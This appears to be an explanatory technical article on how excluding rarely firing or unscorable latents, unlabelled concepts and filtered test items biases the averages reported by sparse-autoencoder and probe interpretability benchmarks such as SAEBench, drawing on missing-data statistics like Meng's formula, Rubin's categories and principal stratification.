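# Selection effects that distort interpretability benchmark results

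## What do evaluations of sparse autoencoders and probes measure?

Interpretability researchers study what a language model represents internally and how it computes with those representations. Two common tools are the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the probe, a simple classifier that detects a labelled property in the same activations. Benchmarks grade both with averages, such as the mean score of an SAE's directions or the mean accuracy of probes over a list of tasks. These averages rarely cover everything they appear to describe. Some directions fire too seldom to score, some properties have too few labelled examples, and researchers discard some test questions because the model gets them wrong. If the excluded items differ from the rest, the average misrepresents the whole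 set, which statisticians call a selection effect.

### Why researchers take activations apart

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Interpreting these vectors one coordinate, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

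In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained how a network can store more properties than it has dimensions, and most later work adopted their explanation. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can use these to store extra properties if few of them are present at once. They trained a tiny network to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. On this account, the meaningful units are directions in the space, which researchers have to find.

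This account is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and can be described concisely. If they are right, there is less need for learned directions, but an average over neurons would still require a rule for which neurons and activations to include.

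### The equations and the vocabulary

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic SAE as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

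Here $x$ is the vector of $d$ activations for one token. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and adds a learned bias $b_{\text{enc}}$. The ReLU function then sets every negative result to zero. The output $z$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $d$, and nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is the activation of one *latent*. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and column $i$ is the direction for latent $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations, which pushes activations towards zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$. In TopK, one of many variants, Gao and colleagues drop the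 penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

The full set of $n$ directions is the *dictionary*, and $n$ is its size or width. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. A latent's *firing frequency* is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so the average latent fires on a share L0/$n$ of tokens. With an L0 of 50 and 65,000 latents, that is about one token in 1,300. If the dictionary is four times as large and L0 stays the same, the average latent fires a quarter as often, so large dictionaries necessarily contain many rare latents.

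Some latents never fire at all. Gao and colleagues call a latent *dead* if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data, counts latents that never fire on its evaluation set. Under both definitions, whether a latent counts as dead depends on the *evaluation corpus*, the text researchers use to score the latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of a general corpus and found that an average of 15% of latents per layer never fired. The figure was 1% on a second corpus that was closer to the SAEs' training data.

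A latent is whatever the SAE learned. A *true feature* is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not any latent captures it. A *concept* is a property that humans have named and labelled in data, such as "written in French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, to include units of information for which humans have no natural description. Latents, true features and concepts need not correspond to one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats all the standard benchmarks as proxies because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features only in artificial data, where the experimenter has chosen them.

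*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes that as dictionaries grow, they recover true features roughly from most to least common in the training data, and reports supporting evidence from SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. If this holds generally, the features a dictionary lacks are mostly rare ones, and averages over latents exclude them because they have no latent to score.

### Scoring a latent through an explanation

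Researchers usually grade latents in bulk with automated interpretability, which tests whether a short description of a latent lets a reader predict where the latent fires. Language models both write the descriptions and make the predictions. The version used by Paulo and colleagues has the following steps.

1. Run the model and the SAE over the evaluation corpus and record where each latent fires.
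2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fired, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short explanation. One latent fired in passages about returning, circling back and being forced to retreat; the explainer described it as words for directional movement, often a return.
3. Give that explanation to a second language model, the judge, together with 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not. Ask which ones activate it. Ten of the activating passages come from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution, so that weak firings count as much as strong ones.
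4. Compute the share of correct answers. A judge that is right on 80 activating passages and 94 others gives the latent a score of 174/200, or 0.87. Guessing gives about 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues call this variant "detection". In a related variant, "fuzzing", the judge decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the right ones. Both methods' scores agree moderately with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing across 81 explanations.

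An SAE's overall score is the mean over a sample of its latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which Chanin describes as the de facto standard suite, samples from latents that are not dead. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training method for SAEs, uses much the same procedure with 128 latents per SAE.

A low score can reflect a poor latent, a poor explainer or a poor prompt, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Their alternative uses no explanation. The judge sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. This removes one source of error, but all of these tests still need text on which the latent fires. A latent that fired a dozen times in the entire corpus cannot supply 40 passages for the explainer and another hundred for the judge.

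### Scoring a concept through a probe

A probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks a concept, collects texts with and without it, records the model's activations on each text, and fits a classifier, typically logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Training on labeled texts sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability that the concept is present. Accuracy on texts held out from training measures how well a simple rule can predict from the activations whether the concept is present.

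An ordinary probe can put weight on every coordinate, but a *k-sparse probe* can use at most $k$ of them, so it tests whether the concept sits in a few identifiable units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed the method for neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and Karvonen and colleagues apply it to SAE latents. They pass each text through the SAE, average each latent's activation over the text's tokens, and rank the latents by how much that average differs between texts with and without the concept. They then fit a logistic regression on the top $k$ latents and test it on held-out texts. Ranking the latents avoids having to test every combination, since a dictionary of 65,000 latents contains about $10^{22}$ possible sets of five. Gao and colleagues used $k = 1$, so they could fit a separate probe on every latent for each of 61 labelled datasets and keep the best one.

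Besides accuracy, a probe can be scored on precision ($P$), the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and recall ($R$), the share of real positives that it detects. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall together to diagnose what a probe has found. For example, a probe for French text with high precision and low recall may have found a unit that responds only to French nouns.

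Chanin ran SAEBench on a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. One-latent probes averaged 0.72 accuracy, five-latent probes averaged 0.85, and the automated interpretability score was 0.84. The last two figures are similar but measure different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four claims that evaluations tend to conflate: that an SAE recovered the structure it was meant to find, that its latents have describable meanings, that they reflect computations the model uses, and that they help with some task. Automated scoring provides evidence for the second claim. A probe shows that a concept can be read from a few latents, but the model itself may not rely on those latents.

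### Four choices behind every average

Any such average depends on which latents, concepts, test items and tokens it includes. Each of these four kinds of unit has a *selection rule*, stated or not, that a unit must meet to be scored, and the rule can exclude units that don't meet it.

The automated score is calculated for each latent and excludes those that fire too rarely to provide examples. Probe benchmarks average over concepts, so their results depend on which concepts people have labelled. SAEBench's standard probing test has 35 tasks, so at $k = 1$ the final classifiers use at most 35 latents, roughly one in 1,900 of a 65,000-latent dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that metrics built on labelled concepts cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents.

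Evaluations also select their test items. RAVEL, a test in SAEBench, checks whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate while leaving other facts alone, and it keeps only the 500 entities on which the model's own answers are most accurate. The choice of tokens is the hardest to notice. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to work poorly for latents that depend on longer stretches of text, and Paulo and Belrose found that judges do worse on passages where a latent fires weakly. The same latent can therefore score differently depending on the mix of strong and weak firings in the test.

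Excluding latents from scoring can raise or lower a benchmark's mean, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dictionary has ten latents, and a latent must fire at least 200 times on the evaluation corpus to get a score. Six pass, with scores of 0.85, 0.95, 0.70, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90. The other four fired 150, 60, 9 and 0 times. The benchmark reports the mean of the six scores, 0.85. The *evaluated share*, the fraction of the population that passes the rule, is 0.6. If a much larger corpus made it possible to score the other four, the mean of the whole dictionary would be 0.73 if they averaged 0.55 and 0.89 if they averaged 0.95, but the published figure is 0.85 in both cases.

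This selection can also change rankings. Suppose a second dictionary of ten latents has nine that pass, with a mean score of 0.82. It ranks below the first dictionary, whose reported mean is 0.85. But if every unscored latent in both dictionaries would have scored 0.55, the second dictionary would rank higher, with a mean of 0.79 over all its latents compared with 0.73 for the first.

Repeating the benchmark does not reveal the problem, because the rule excludes the same latents every time. Chanin ran the automated score five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and got a standard deviation of only 0.004. That spread reflects random sampling among the eligible latents and variation in the language models' answers, not the effect of the exclusion.

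Real dictionaries, like the invented pair, differ in the share of their latents that is evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability scores generally rise as dictionaries grow from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But when Paulo and colleagues compared two sizes of SAE on the same 10 million tokens, about 30% of latents in the 131,000-latent dictionaries fired no more than 200 times, against around 10% in a 16,000-latent one. A minimum-firing rule would therefore exclude a larger share of the wide dictionary's latents from its mean score. Whether this makes the wide dictionary look better depends on how its rare latents would have scored. Leaving out concepts, test items or weakly active tokens creates the same uncertainty about the reported averages, rankings and trends.

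## When does leaving features out bias an average?

Leaving latents out biases an average only if they would have scored differently, on average, from the latents that remain. A few lines of algebra give the size of the error. Let $Y$ be a latent's score, whether or not anyone has measured it. Let $R$ be 1 if the latent passes the selection rule and 0 if it fails, so that the mean of $R$ over the dictionary is the evaluated share, $p$. Write $\bar{Y}$ for the mean score of the whole dictionary, $\bar{Y}_1$ for the mean over latents that pass and $\bar{Y}_0$ for the mean over the rest. The full mean is a weighted mix of the two parts:

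$$\bar{Y} = p\,\bar{Y}_1 + (1-p)\,\bar{Y}_0$$

A benchmark that reports $\bar{Y}_1$ as if it described every latent is using a *complete-case average*. Subtracting the equation above from $\bar{Y}_1$ gives its error:

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y} = (1-p)\,(\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0)$$

The error in the average is the share of latents left out multiplied by the difference between the mean of those kept and the mean of those dropped. Dropping 1% of latents can therefore shift the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.01. Even dropping half of them causes no error if the two halves have the same mean.

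The same error can be written as a covariance. Unscored latents contribute zero to the product $RY$, so the mean of $RY$ over the dictionary is $p\bar{Y}_1$. The covariance of $R$ and $Y$ is that mean minus the product of their separate means, or $p\bar{Y}_1 - p\bar{Y}$. Dividing by $p$ gives

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, Y)}{p}$$

In the invented dictionary of ten latents, six passed, with a mean score of 0.85. Suppose the other four would have scored 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, a mean of 0.55. The mean of the six is then too high by the fraction left out times the gap between the two means, which is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. Using the covariance gives the same error. The mean of all ten is 0.73, so the covariance between passing and score is 0.6 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.072, and dividing by the fraction that passed, 0.6, gives 0.12.

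When a benchmark compares two dictionaries, the error in the difference between their scores is the first dictionary's error minus the second's, so equal errors cancel and leave the ranking unchanged. The two invented dictionaries swapped ranks because their errors were unequal. The rule excluded four latents from the first, giving an error of 0.12, and one from the second, giving an error of only 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027.

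### Meng's formula

A covariance is hard to judge by eye. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split it into three factors. Covariance equals correlation times the two standard deviations, and a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by $p$ leaves

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y} = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sigma_Y \times \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

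Here $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole dictionary, and $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation between passing the rule and scoring well. Meng calls the correlation a measure of data quality, the standard deviation a measure of problem difficulty, and the last term a measure of data quantity. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how the features were selected. It doesn't account for errors in the recorded scores, so any error from a poor explainer or judge is additional.

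In the ten-latent example, the correlation is 0.84, the standard deviation is 0.175 and the last term is 0.816, so their product is 0.12. That correlation is extreme, so the table gives the error for weaker correlations, assuming a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Correlation between passing and scoring well | 90% pass | 70% pass | 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
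| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.075 |

In the 131,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied, requiring at least 200 firings per latent would leave roughly the proportion of latents shown in the middle column. At that proportion, even a correlation of 0.1 would produce an error more than twice the 0.004 spread that Chanin found between repeat runs.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of units that a simple random sample of the whole population would need to be equally accurate. It is approximately

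$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,Y}^2}$$

If 70% of latents pass and the correlation between passing and score is 0.1, the effective sample size is 233. Scoring all 92,000 eligible latents in a dictionary of 131,000 then gives as accurate an estimate of the dictionary's mean score as scoring 233 latents drawn at random from the full set. Meng, studying the 2016 US presidential election, estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as informative as a random sample of about 400.

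A correlation of 0.005 between whether a latent is included and its value would hardly matter in an SAE dictionary, and selection has to be stronger than that to mislead a benchmark. The error in the average is $\rho_{R,Y}\sqrt{N-1}$ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, where $N$ is the size of the population. For a correlation of 0.005, that is about 76 standard errors among 231 million voters, but only 1.3 among 65,000 latents.

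Most benchmarks score a small random sample of the eligible latents, which adds noise on top of the selection error. With 128 latents and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.013, slightly more than the 0.010 selection error in the table's first row. Scoring every eligible latent would nearly eliminate the noise, but the average would still be off by 0.010. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a 99% sample has almost no error even if the selection is somewhat biased, but that size does little to reduce selection error in large samples without near-complete coverage.

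Calculating the correlation requires data on the unscored latents too, because $R$ equals 1 for every scored one. Meng needed the true totals from the later election to calculate it for voters. For latents left out only because they rarely activate, running the SAE over much more text could supply the missing data.

### Why the scores are missing

The size of the correlation depends on why latents go unscored. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now sort such processes into three categories. Let $X$ be what the evaluator knows about every latent, scored or not, such as its layer and firing frequency.

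Scores are *missing completely at random* if every latent has the same chance of being scored, regardless of its $X$ and $Y$. This would be true if, to save money, a benchmark scored only 1,000 latents drawn uniformly at random from the whole dictionary. The mean of the scored latents would then differ from the full mean only by chance.

They are *missing at random* if the chance depends on $X$ but, among latents with the same $X$, not on the score:

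$$P(R = 1 \mid X, Y) = P(R = 1 \mid X)$$

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because a complete-case average, which uses only the scored latents, can still be wrong under this condition. Suppose 60% of latents are common, with a mean score of 0.85, and 40% are rare, with a mean of 0.65. Rare latents need more text, so the evaluator scores a random 90% of the common ones and a random 30% of the rare ones. The full mean is 0.77, but the scored mean is 0.81 because common latents make up too much of the scored sample. An evaluator who knows the frequencies can average each group separately and weight the results at 60% and 40%, which recovers 0.77.

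Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance that a score is missing still depends on its value after accounting for $X$. For example, an evaluator might drop latents for which the explainer model returns no usable explanation. Of two latents in the same layer with the same firing frequency, the less interpretable one is then more likely to be dropped, so reweighting by layer and frequency does not remove the bias.

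Statisticians have used these terms loosely. In *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, Van Buuren credits Rubin's 1976 paper with all three categories, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the term "missing completely at random" doesn't appear in that paper. Rubin instead paired "missing at random" with a separate condition, that the observed data are "observed at random". Seaman and colleagues also found that "missing at random" is used in two senses. Rubin's condition applies only to the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A benchmark that applies one rule to many dictionaries and corpora needs the stronger condition, because the pattern of gaps changes each time.

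A minimum-firing rule satisfies the equation for missing at random exactly, because whether a latent passes depends only on its firing count, which the evaluator knows for every latent, but reweighting is still impossible. Reweighting worked in the example because the evaluator scored 30% of the rare latents, so each of those could represent about three. Under a hard cutoff of 200 firings, no latent below the cutoff has a score, and any figure for that group is an extrapolation from latents above it. Statisticians call the missing condition *positivity*. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it as a requirement that complete data have a probability above zero at every possible value of the variables. A hard cutoff violates this requirement by design, since latents below it have no chance of being scored.

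Mathur and colleagues stress that the category of missingness also depends on which variables the analysis includes. If a paper reports scores without firing frequencies, its readers may have data missing not at random even though the evaluator, who has the frequencies, does not.

Analysis can't remove the need for judgment here. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes inference from incomplete data as resting on subjective, untestable assumptions about the missing values. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, show that data can contradict some assumptions about missingness. But that offers little help when only the score is missing, because nobody can compare scored and unscored latents on a value that only the scored ones have.

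### Selection on a common effect

Mohan and Pearl show that an analyst can determine the category from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it may affect. A graph for SAE scoring needs four variables: how specific a latent's trigger is, how often the latent fires, how interpretable it is, and whether it gets a score.

Suppose latents with very specific triggers fire less often and are easier to explain. In a causal graph, specificity then has arrows to both frequency and interpretability. A minimum-firing rule adds an arrow from frequency to scoring. Interpretability has no direct effect on scoring, but the path between them through specificity and frequency makes them correlated, which biases the mean over scored latents. Comparing latents of equal frequency blocks this path, so the scores are missing at random given frequency, although the hard cutoff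 still violates positivity because latents below it are never scored. If the evaluator also discards latents that the explainer cannot describe, interpretability has a direct arrow to scoring. Conditioning on other variables cannot block that arrow, so the scores are missing not at random.

With that second arrow, frequency and interpretability both affect whether a latent is scored, so looking only at scored latents can create an association between the two that doesn't exist in the full dictionary. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, give the example of a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their illness. Berkson's 1946 paper, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table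 analysis to hospital data*, described a version of this effect, now usually called Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated diseases can appear linked among inpatients if each makes admission more likely. Hernán and colleagues argue that many biases with different names, including volunteer and non-response bias, share this structure. They credit Pearl and Spirtes with first describing it in causal graphs.

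In a hypothetical SAE dictionary of 1,000 latents, half are common and half are rare, and half of each group have a clear meaning. The evaluator scores all 500 common latents, but scores a rare latent only if its few examples suggest an explanation. This happens for 200 of the 250 clear rare latents and 50 of the 250 unclear ones. Among scored latents, 80% of the rare ones are therefore clear, compared with 50% of the common ones. A researcher would conclude that rare latents are easier to interpret, even though the selection rule produced the entire difference. The rule also raises the overall average, since 60% of scored latents are clear, compared with 50% of the full dictionary.

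Hernán and colleagues discuss associations between two variables, but an average can be biased even without a common effect. If latents are selected for scoring only by whether they fire often enough, the relationship between frequency and interpretability among the scored latents is accurate for frequencies above the threshold. The mean interpretability score is still biased if latents below the threshold differ in average interpretability from those above it.

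Mathur and colleagues show that using every available variable to fill gaps in data, as is commonly recommended, can introduce bias where none existed. They recommend using variables that causally affect either the quantity of interest or whether it is missing. In their data on changes in sexual identity in Stockholm, their method excluded income, and including it pulled the estimates towards zero.

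Suppose that whether a latent gets scored depends only on its frequency, and that frequency is unrelated to interpretability. The unadjusted mean over scored latents is then correct. Suppose also that a public website counts how often people view each latent, and that common latents and interpretable latents both attract views. Among latents with equal views, the common ones tend to be less interpretable, because their frequency already accounts for some of their views. Adjusting for views would therefore introduce an error.

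### Scores that are missing and scores that do not exist

The algebra so far assumes that every latent has a score, even if it hasn't been measured. A latent that fires only on rare text does have one, and we could measure it with a larger corpus. But a latent whose encoder weights never give a positive value on any possible input has no firing pattern to explain, so it has no score.

No finite corpus is enough to distinguish these cases. If a latent fires on a share $f$ of tokens, independently on each token, the chance that it never fires in $T$ tokens is about $e^{-fT}$. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token corpus. Using different text can help as much as using more text. In work by Paulo and colleagues, 15% of latents didn't fire on a general corpus but only 1% didn't fire on a second corpus, so nearly all of the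 15% must have fired on the second.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who die before the end of a trial, and call it *truncation by death*. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) considers a trial that measures quality of life after two years. He argues that quality of life is undefined for patients who have died, so techniques for filling in missing data do not apply. His invented example divides patients into four groups by whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it.

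| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Survive, quality of life 900 | Survive, quality of life 700 |
| 40% | Survive, quality of life 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Survive, quality of life 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, and it improves quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it. Yet treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750, so comparing survivors makes the drug look harmful. This happens because only the treated average includes frail patients whom the drug kept alive. To solve this problem, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed *principal stratification*, which compares outcomes only within a group defined by whether patients would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. Here, that group is the patients who would survive either way.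 *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) adds that membership of that group can depend on circumstances such as age, since some patients would survive either way if they were young but not if they were old.

The same problem arises when comparing the live latents of two SAEs. Suppose a narrow dictionary captures 500 of a model's true features, with a mean score of 0.85. A wide one captures the same 500 with a mean of 0.90, and 300 more with a mean of 0.70. The wide dictionary's overall mean is 0.825, lower than the narrow one's, even though it scores higher on the shared features and captures more features. The counterpart of Rubin's comparison is the mean over shared features, which is 0.90 for the wide dictionary and 0.85 for the narrow one.

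Unlike a doctor, who can give a patient only one treatment, a researcher can train both SAEs on the same activations. But the researcher must then decide which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other, and nobody can fully check the answer without a list of the model's true features.

Giving dead latents a score of zero fills the gap, but the choice of zero is a value judgment. Rubin objects to giving dead patients a zero because it mixes facts with a judgment about how bad death is compared with a poor quality of life. If 10% of a dictionary's latents are dead and the rest average 0.80, the overall mean is 0.72 when dead latents count as 0 and 0.77 when they count as 0.5, the score for guessing. A zero may be reasonable for someone who wants to penalise wasted capacity, but the result is no longer a measure of interpretability. Reporting the mean over live latents and the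 share of dead ones separately avoids the judgment.

*The estimands framework*, a guide to international rules for clinical trials, explains that trial designers can sometimes ask what would have happened without an interruption, but usually not what would have happened without a death, because they cannot specify how the patient would have avoided it. Similarly, the hypothetical question makes sense for a rare latent because more text would answer it, but answering it for a latent that cannot fire would require a different latent.

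### Which average is the benchmark estimating?

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an average is meant to estimate, including which population it covers and how much weight each member gets. An average can be biased only relative to an estimand. Meng makes this point about data quality in general, noting that the same dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

The mean over latents gives every latent equal weight and describes a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The mean over firings weights each latent by how often it fires, and describes a randomly chosen activation on ordinary text:

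$$\bar{Y}_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i Y_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The first bias identity still holds for a weighted mean if $p$ is the scored latents' share of the total weight. Suppose 70% of latents pass the rule and fire 2,000 times each, while the other 30% fire 50 times each. The first group's average score is 0.85 and the second's is 0.55. In a mean over latents, the rule leaves out 30% of the weight, so the error is 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.55) = 0.09. In a mean over firings, it leaves out only 1.1% of the weight, so the error is about 0.003.

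Whether to average over latents or over firings depends on the question. Someone who wants to explain a typical sentence through its active latents cares mostly about firings. An auditor searching a dictionary for signs of a dangerous capability may care most about latents that almost never fire, and an average over firings gives those latents almost no weight.

A mean over concepts averages over properties that people have labelled, rather than over latents. A probe can use any latent that helps, so a firing threshold for automated scoring doesn't affect this mean. Its errors come from leaving out concepts that have too few labelled examples to test. If 90 tested concepts have a mean probe accuracy of 0.90 and the ten excluded ones would have averaged 0.70, the reported 0.90 overstates the mean over all 100 by 0.02. If the ten are the ones that matter for safety, an equal-weight average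 is the wrong quantity to estimate, and the relevant figure is 0.70.

### The case for leaving latents out

Evaluators have good reasons to exclude rare latents, most obviously the compute needed to find enough examples. For a latent that fires once in a million tokens, collecting the 140 activating passages that Paulo and colleagues use would take about 140 million tokens, 14 times as many as they ran. For one that fires once in 100 million tokens, it would take 14 billion.

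An evaluator who only wants a dictionary's mean score gains little by excluding latents with noisy scores, and may introduce a bias much larger than the noise removed. If a latent has a true score of 0.85 and is tested on only 20 passages, its measured score has a standard error of 0.08, which is far too large to judge that latent on its own. But independent errors largely cancel in an average, so the mean over 1,000 such latents has a standard error of only 0.0025.

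Scarce examples also cause an error that averaging over many latents does not remove. An explainer that sees three passages is likely to write a worse explanation than one that sees 40, so the score would understate how interpretable the latent is. Including rare latents under those conditions replaces a selection error with a measurement error, which could be larger. Excluding them is reasonable until the evaluator has enough text to score them fairly.

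Permanently dead latents are a simpler case because they have no score to leave out. An evaluator can also state openly that the average covers only some latents, such as those that fire at least 200 times in 10 million tokens of a named corpus. The mean is then correct for those latents, but not necessarily for the whole dictionary. Two dictionaries are still difficult to compare, because the same threshold can include a much larger share of one than of the other. Readers can account for this only if the benchmark publishes the evaluated share beside each score.

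## Which latents do published evaluations leave unscored?

Evaluators leave out latents that never fire, that fire too few times or too weakly, or that lack some kind of example the scoring procedure needs. Most papers state at least one such rule, but few give the counts needed to calculate the share of latents evaluated. In those that do, the share of sampled latents that met the rule ranges from 6.5% to 94%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports both the lowest figure and the most detailed counts. It studies how much automated scores depend on how researchers produce them.

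### SAEBench's settings

SAEBench computes its automated interpretability score on a sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead. Karvonen and colleagues run these latents over 2 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text, in contexts of 128 tokens, and use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The small corpus fits their requirement that evaluations finish within one or two hours per SAE, and this evaluation takes about nine minutes.

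The selection comes from excluding dead latents, not from the random sampling. The published settings omit both the number of times a latent must fire to avoid being counted as dead and the number of latents that met this condition.

The scoring procedure also implies a minimum firing rate. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench collects 29 windows of 21 tokens for each latent. Twelve contain the latent's strongest separate firings, seven contain weaker firings, and ten come from random positions. The judge's test uses two of the strongest, two of the weaker and all ten random windows, which leaves 15 for writing the explanation. To fill the 19 activating windows, a latent must fire separately about 19 times in 2 million tokens, or once in roughly 105,000.

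Most latents in a moderate-sized dictionary should fire often enough to be scored. With an L0 of 50 and 65,000 latents, the average latent fires about 1,500 times in 2 million tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated dictionaries of about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a series of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At the same L0, the average latent in these dictionaries fires only about 95 times, so a latent that fires a fifth as often is at the limit for scoring.

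*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the SAEBench procedure to test whether latents that stop activating when a prompt combines a noun with an adjective are less interpretable than others. The researchers discard any latent with no activations left after they set aside its strongest examples, because they then have no weaker ones to sample. They keep spare candidates so that each group still has 100 scored latents however many they discard. The sample size therefore doesn't show what share of the candidates could be scored.

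SAEBench's ten random windows also allow a high score without a useful explanation. If a latent fires in none of them, a judge that answers "inactive" for all 14 test windows is right ten times and scores 0.71. Guessing scores about 0.5 in the balanced test that Paulo and colleagues use. An analyst who fills in missing SAEBench scores with the score for a useless explanation should therefore use about 0.71.

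### Conventions from before 2025

Researchers set dead latents aside before SAEBench existed. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens, a definition they took from Anthropic's 2024 dictionary paper. They report that Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive, so a mean over live latents would cover 35% of it. Gao and colleagues' training methods cut the dead share to 7% in their own largest dictionary.

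The rule can remove even more latents in other fields. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 50% to 95% of latents go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. It attributes this to a few internal dimensions that have large values on every input, which keep most latents inactive from the start of training. Evaluating on more inputs would not activate those latents, so they would still have no score.

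Evaluators still exclude dead latents, but many now test for them on less text. A latent that fires once in 5 million tokens on average has a 14% chance of never firing in the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues used. That chance rises to 67% for SAEBench's 2 million tokens and 94% for the 320,000 that van der Ben and colleagues used.

Requirements for a certain number of examples also date from this period. Gao and colleagues explained latents with short patterns of tokens instead of sentences. They took up to 16 random firings, trimmed each passage to the shortest ending that still activated the latent, and checked which tokens they could replace with a wildcard. They used another 16 firings to measure recall. Because 16 is only the maximum for building an explanation, a latent that fires less often can stay in the average, though its explanation is less reliable.

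Paulo and colleagues removed latents that fired on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens in one set of experiments, which tested whether a language model could describe how a latent changes the model's output. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for specialised domains, requires at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and scores at most 1,000 latents. The first minimum is one firing per 50,000 tokens and the second is about one per 196,000, so the medical study admits latents that are roughly four times as rare.

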